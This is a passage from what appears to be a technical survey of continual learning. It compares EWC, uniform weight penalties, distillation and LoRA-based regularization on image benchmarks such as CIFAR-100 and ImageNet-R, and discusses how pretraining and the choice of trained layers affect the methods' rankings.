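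Smith and colleagues first had to change how the output layer trains, because EWC reached only 7.3% accuracy with an ordinary softmax. They replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, which reduces the effect of new images on old logits, and added distillation from the old network. Neither change was enough for EWC by itself, but together they raised its accuracy to 22.7%. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent, with separate probabilities throughout.

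| Method | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Distillation | 25.2 | 26.6 |
| Distillation and EWC | 22.7 | 31.1 |
| Distillation and uniform penalty | 21.6 | 35.6 |

Adding either penalty to distillation makes it slightly worse when the network starts from random weights, but with a pretrained network, EWC adds 4.5 points and the uniform penalty adds 9. Smith and colleagues found that pretraining had little effect on how much the penalised networks forgot but greatly improved how well they learned new tasks. Good features need less change, so a penalty on change interferes less with learning. The large first task had the same effect in the tests with exemplars.

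The uniform penalty beats EWC by 4.5 points in this comparison but by only 1.9 in a second set of results in the same paper. The lead is much larger on ImageNet-R, whose 200 classes Smith and colleagues split into ten tasks of 20. They used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them through attention layers, and trained only the projection matrices in those layers.

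The uniform penalty reached 76.1%, close to the 77.1% from training on all tasks together. EWC reached 64.7%, distillation 66.7%, and sequential training with the same kind of classifier 48.9%. The uniform penalty also matched the best of the prompting methods, which keep the network frozen and learn small extra inputs for it.

A uniform penalty contains no information about which weights matter or how they interact. It can still bring a network close to the accuracy of joint training on 200 classes, so high class-incremental accuracy does not require a detailed description of the old loss. On permuted MNIST, however, where the weights started at random, Benzing found that estimated importances clearly beat equal ones.

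Smith and colleagues explain the difference by what each penalty protects. EWC has no importances until the first task ends, so nothing holds the pretrained weights in place during that task. The uniform penalty applies from the start and keeps the weights near their pretrained values, which are useful for future tasks as well as past ones.

In the earlier example of white and black cats, a pretrained network would start with features for the shapes of animals, but the first task depends only on coat colour. EWC would therefore give low importance to many of the weights behind the shape features, and later training could change them, although the network will need them to tell cats from dogs. A uniform penalty would protect these weights, but EWC would not, even with a perfect estimate of the first task's curvature, because that task's loss doesn't depend on them.

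The measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it. On ImageNet-R, EWC and the uniform penalty resulted in similarly little forgetting, so EWC's penalty was not simply too weak. But the two methods differ both in their importances and in whether they restrict learning during the first task. Smith and colleagues don't report results for EWC with a uniform penalty during the first task, which would separate the two effects.

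### Which layers are trained

In the ImageNet-R test, most of the network stayed frozen, and a different choice of layers to train might have changed the ranking. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) studied this choice with online EWC, SI, LwF and two other methods. They divided a ResNet-18 into its eight blocks and trained the last one, two, three or six blocks, or all eight. They repeated each experiment with 11 task orders on CIFAR-100 and four sets of small greyscale images.

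They compared the methods' rankings at different depths with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average τ ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 across datasets. Five methods form ten pairs, so changing the depth reverses the order of about one pair at 0.79 and two or three at 0.49. The rankings differed most between training one block and training all eight. Training more blocks also tended to increase forgetting, steadily for SI but less regularly for online EWC.

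These tests are task-incremental, so they don't show how depth affects the choice among all classes. The network was not pretrained, so the frozen blocks kept their random initial weights. Iordache and colleagues used the same penalty strengths at every depth, so some of the changes in ranking may come from strengths that suited some depths better than others. Their results are a reason for caution about any ranking from a single set-up, including the uniform penalty's large lead over EWC on ImageNet-R.

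### Penalties on low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters trained when adapting a large pretrained network. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a change to it, $AB$, the product of two narrow matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 10, LoRA trains 15,360 parameters instead of 589,824.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, combined LoRA with EWC. For each new task, they train a fresh pair of matrices with the loss

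$$L(A,B)=L_{\text{new}}(A,B)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,\big((AB)_{ij}\big)^2$$

where $F_{ij}$ is the importance of one entry of the full matrix $W$. After the task, they add $AB$ to $W$, compute new importances and add them to the running total. They store no old images, and the storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

The table gives final accuracy in per cent for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a version of ImageNet with many more classes. DomainNet contains images in six styles, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that standard classifiers often get wrong. The last column shows how much of the gap between LoRA and joint training the penalty closes.

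| Dataset | Classes | Tasks | LoRA | LoRA with EWC | All tasks together | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10 | 83.0 | 87.9 | 92.8 | 50% |
| DomainNet | 345 | 5 | 69.8 | 73.5 | 76.8 | 52% |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | 10 | 64.9 | 72.9 | 81.7 | 48% |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | 10 | 40.0 | 59.9 | 65.0 | 80% |

When Masana and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, EWC closed only 5% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training. Here it closes about half or more of the remaining gap, even with 345 classes, using one importance number per weight. A large label set alone therefore does not make a diagonal penalty fail.

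The penalty also interferes less with new learning. On CIFAR-100, networks with LoRA alone kept 87.6% of their best accuracy on old tasks, and adding EWC raised this to 94.5%. Accuracy on each new task, relative to a network trained on that task alone, fell only from 98.9% to 98.0%. On ImageNet-R it fell further, from 99.6% to 93.2%.

EWC added 2.8 points to LoRA's accuracy when CIFAR-100 was split into five tasks, and 10.7 points when it was split into twenty. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless warn that EWC's importance estimates become less accurate as the number of tasks grows.

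Their experiments also include a small test of parameter interaction. An easier way to combine EWC with LoRA is to give every entry of $A$ and $B$ its own importance, but this ignores that the entries multiply each other. If the rank is 1 and the change to a weight is $ab$, then changing $b$ has no effect on the weight when $a$ is 0, and changes the weight by twice as much as $b$ when $a$ is 2. Computing importances for the product takes this into account. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 83.0% without a penalty, 86.4% with separate importances for $A$ and $B$, and 87.9% with importances for the product. Accounting for the interaction therefore added 1.5 points, less than the 3.4 points gained by adding the simpler penalty.

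How the Fisher was computed mattered even less. The exact Fisher on 500 images gave 88.3% and the empirical Fisher gave 87.9%, a difference within the usual variation between runs. But the best penalty strengths were 100,000 and 10 million, respectively, so poor scaling could ruin EWC here even though the choice of estimate makes little difference after tuning.

### What pretraining supplies

Most of the high accuracy in these tests comes from the pretrained network rather than the penalty. Sequential training without LoRA or EWC reached 79.1% on CIFAR-100 in experiments by Zheng and colleagues, compared with about 10% for networks that start from random weights.

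Pretraining can also provide the comparisons between classes that class-incremental training leaves out. ImageNet-R contains artistic versions of 200 ImageNet classes. Smith and colleagues divided these classes into tasks, but they started from a network trained on ImageNet, which had already learned to tell photographs of all 200 classes apart. Keeping its weights nearly unchanged preserves features that separate classes from different tasks. If no earlier training has produced such features, a penalty can't preserve them. Masana and colleagues excluded pretrained networks from their survey partly because the classes seen in pretraining can give a method this advantage.

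Good features still don't guarantee good predictions, because the output layer must also stay balanced between old and new classes. Sequential training scored only 8.5% on CIFAR-100 from the pretrained ResNet-18, and EWC failed on the frozen pretrained features that de Haan and colleagues used. On ImageNet-R, Smith and colleagues raised sequential training from 10.1% to 48.9% just by replacing its classifier with the one from the prompting methods, with no penalty on the weights.
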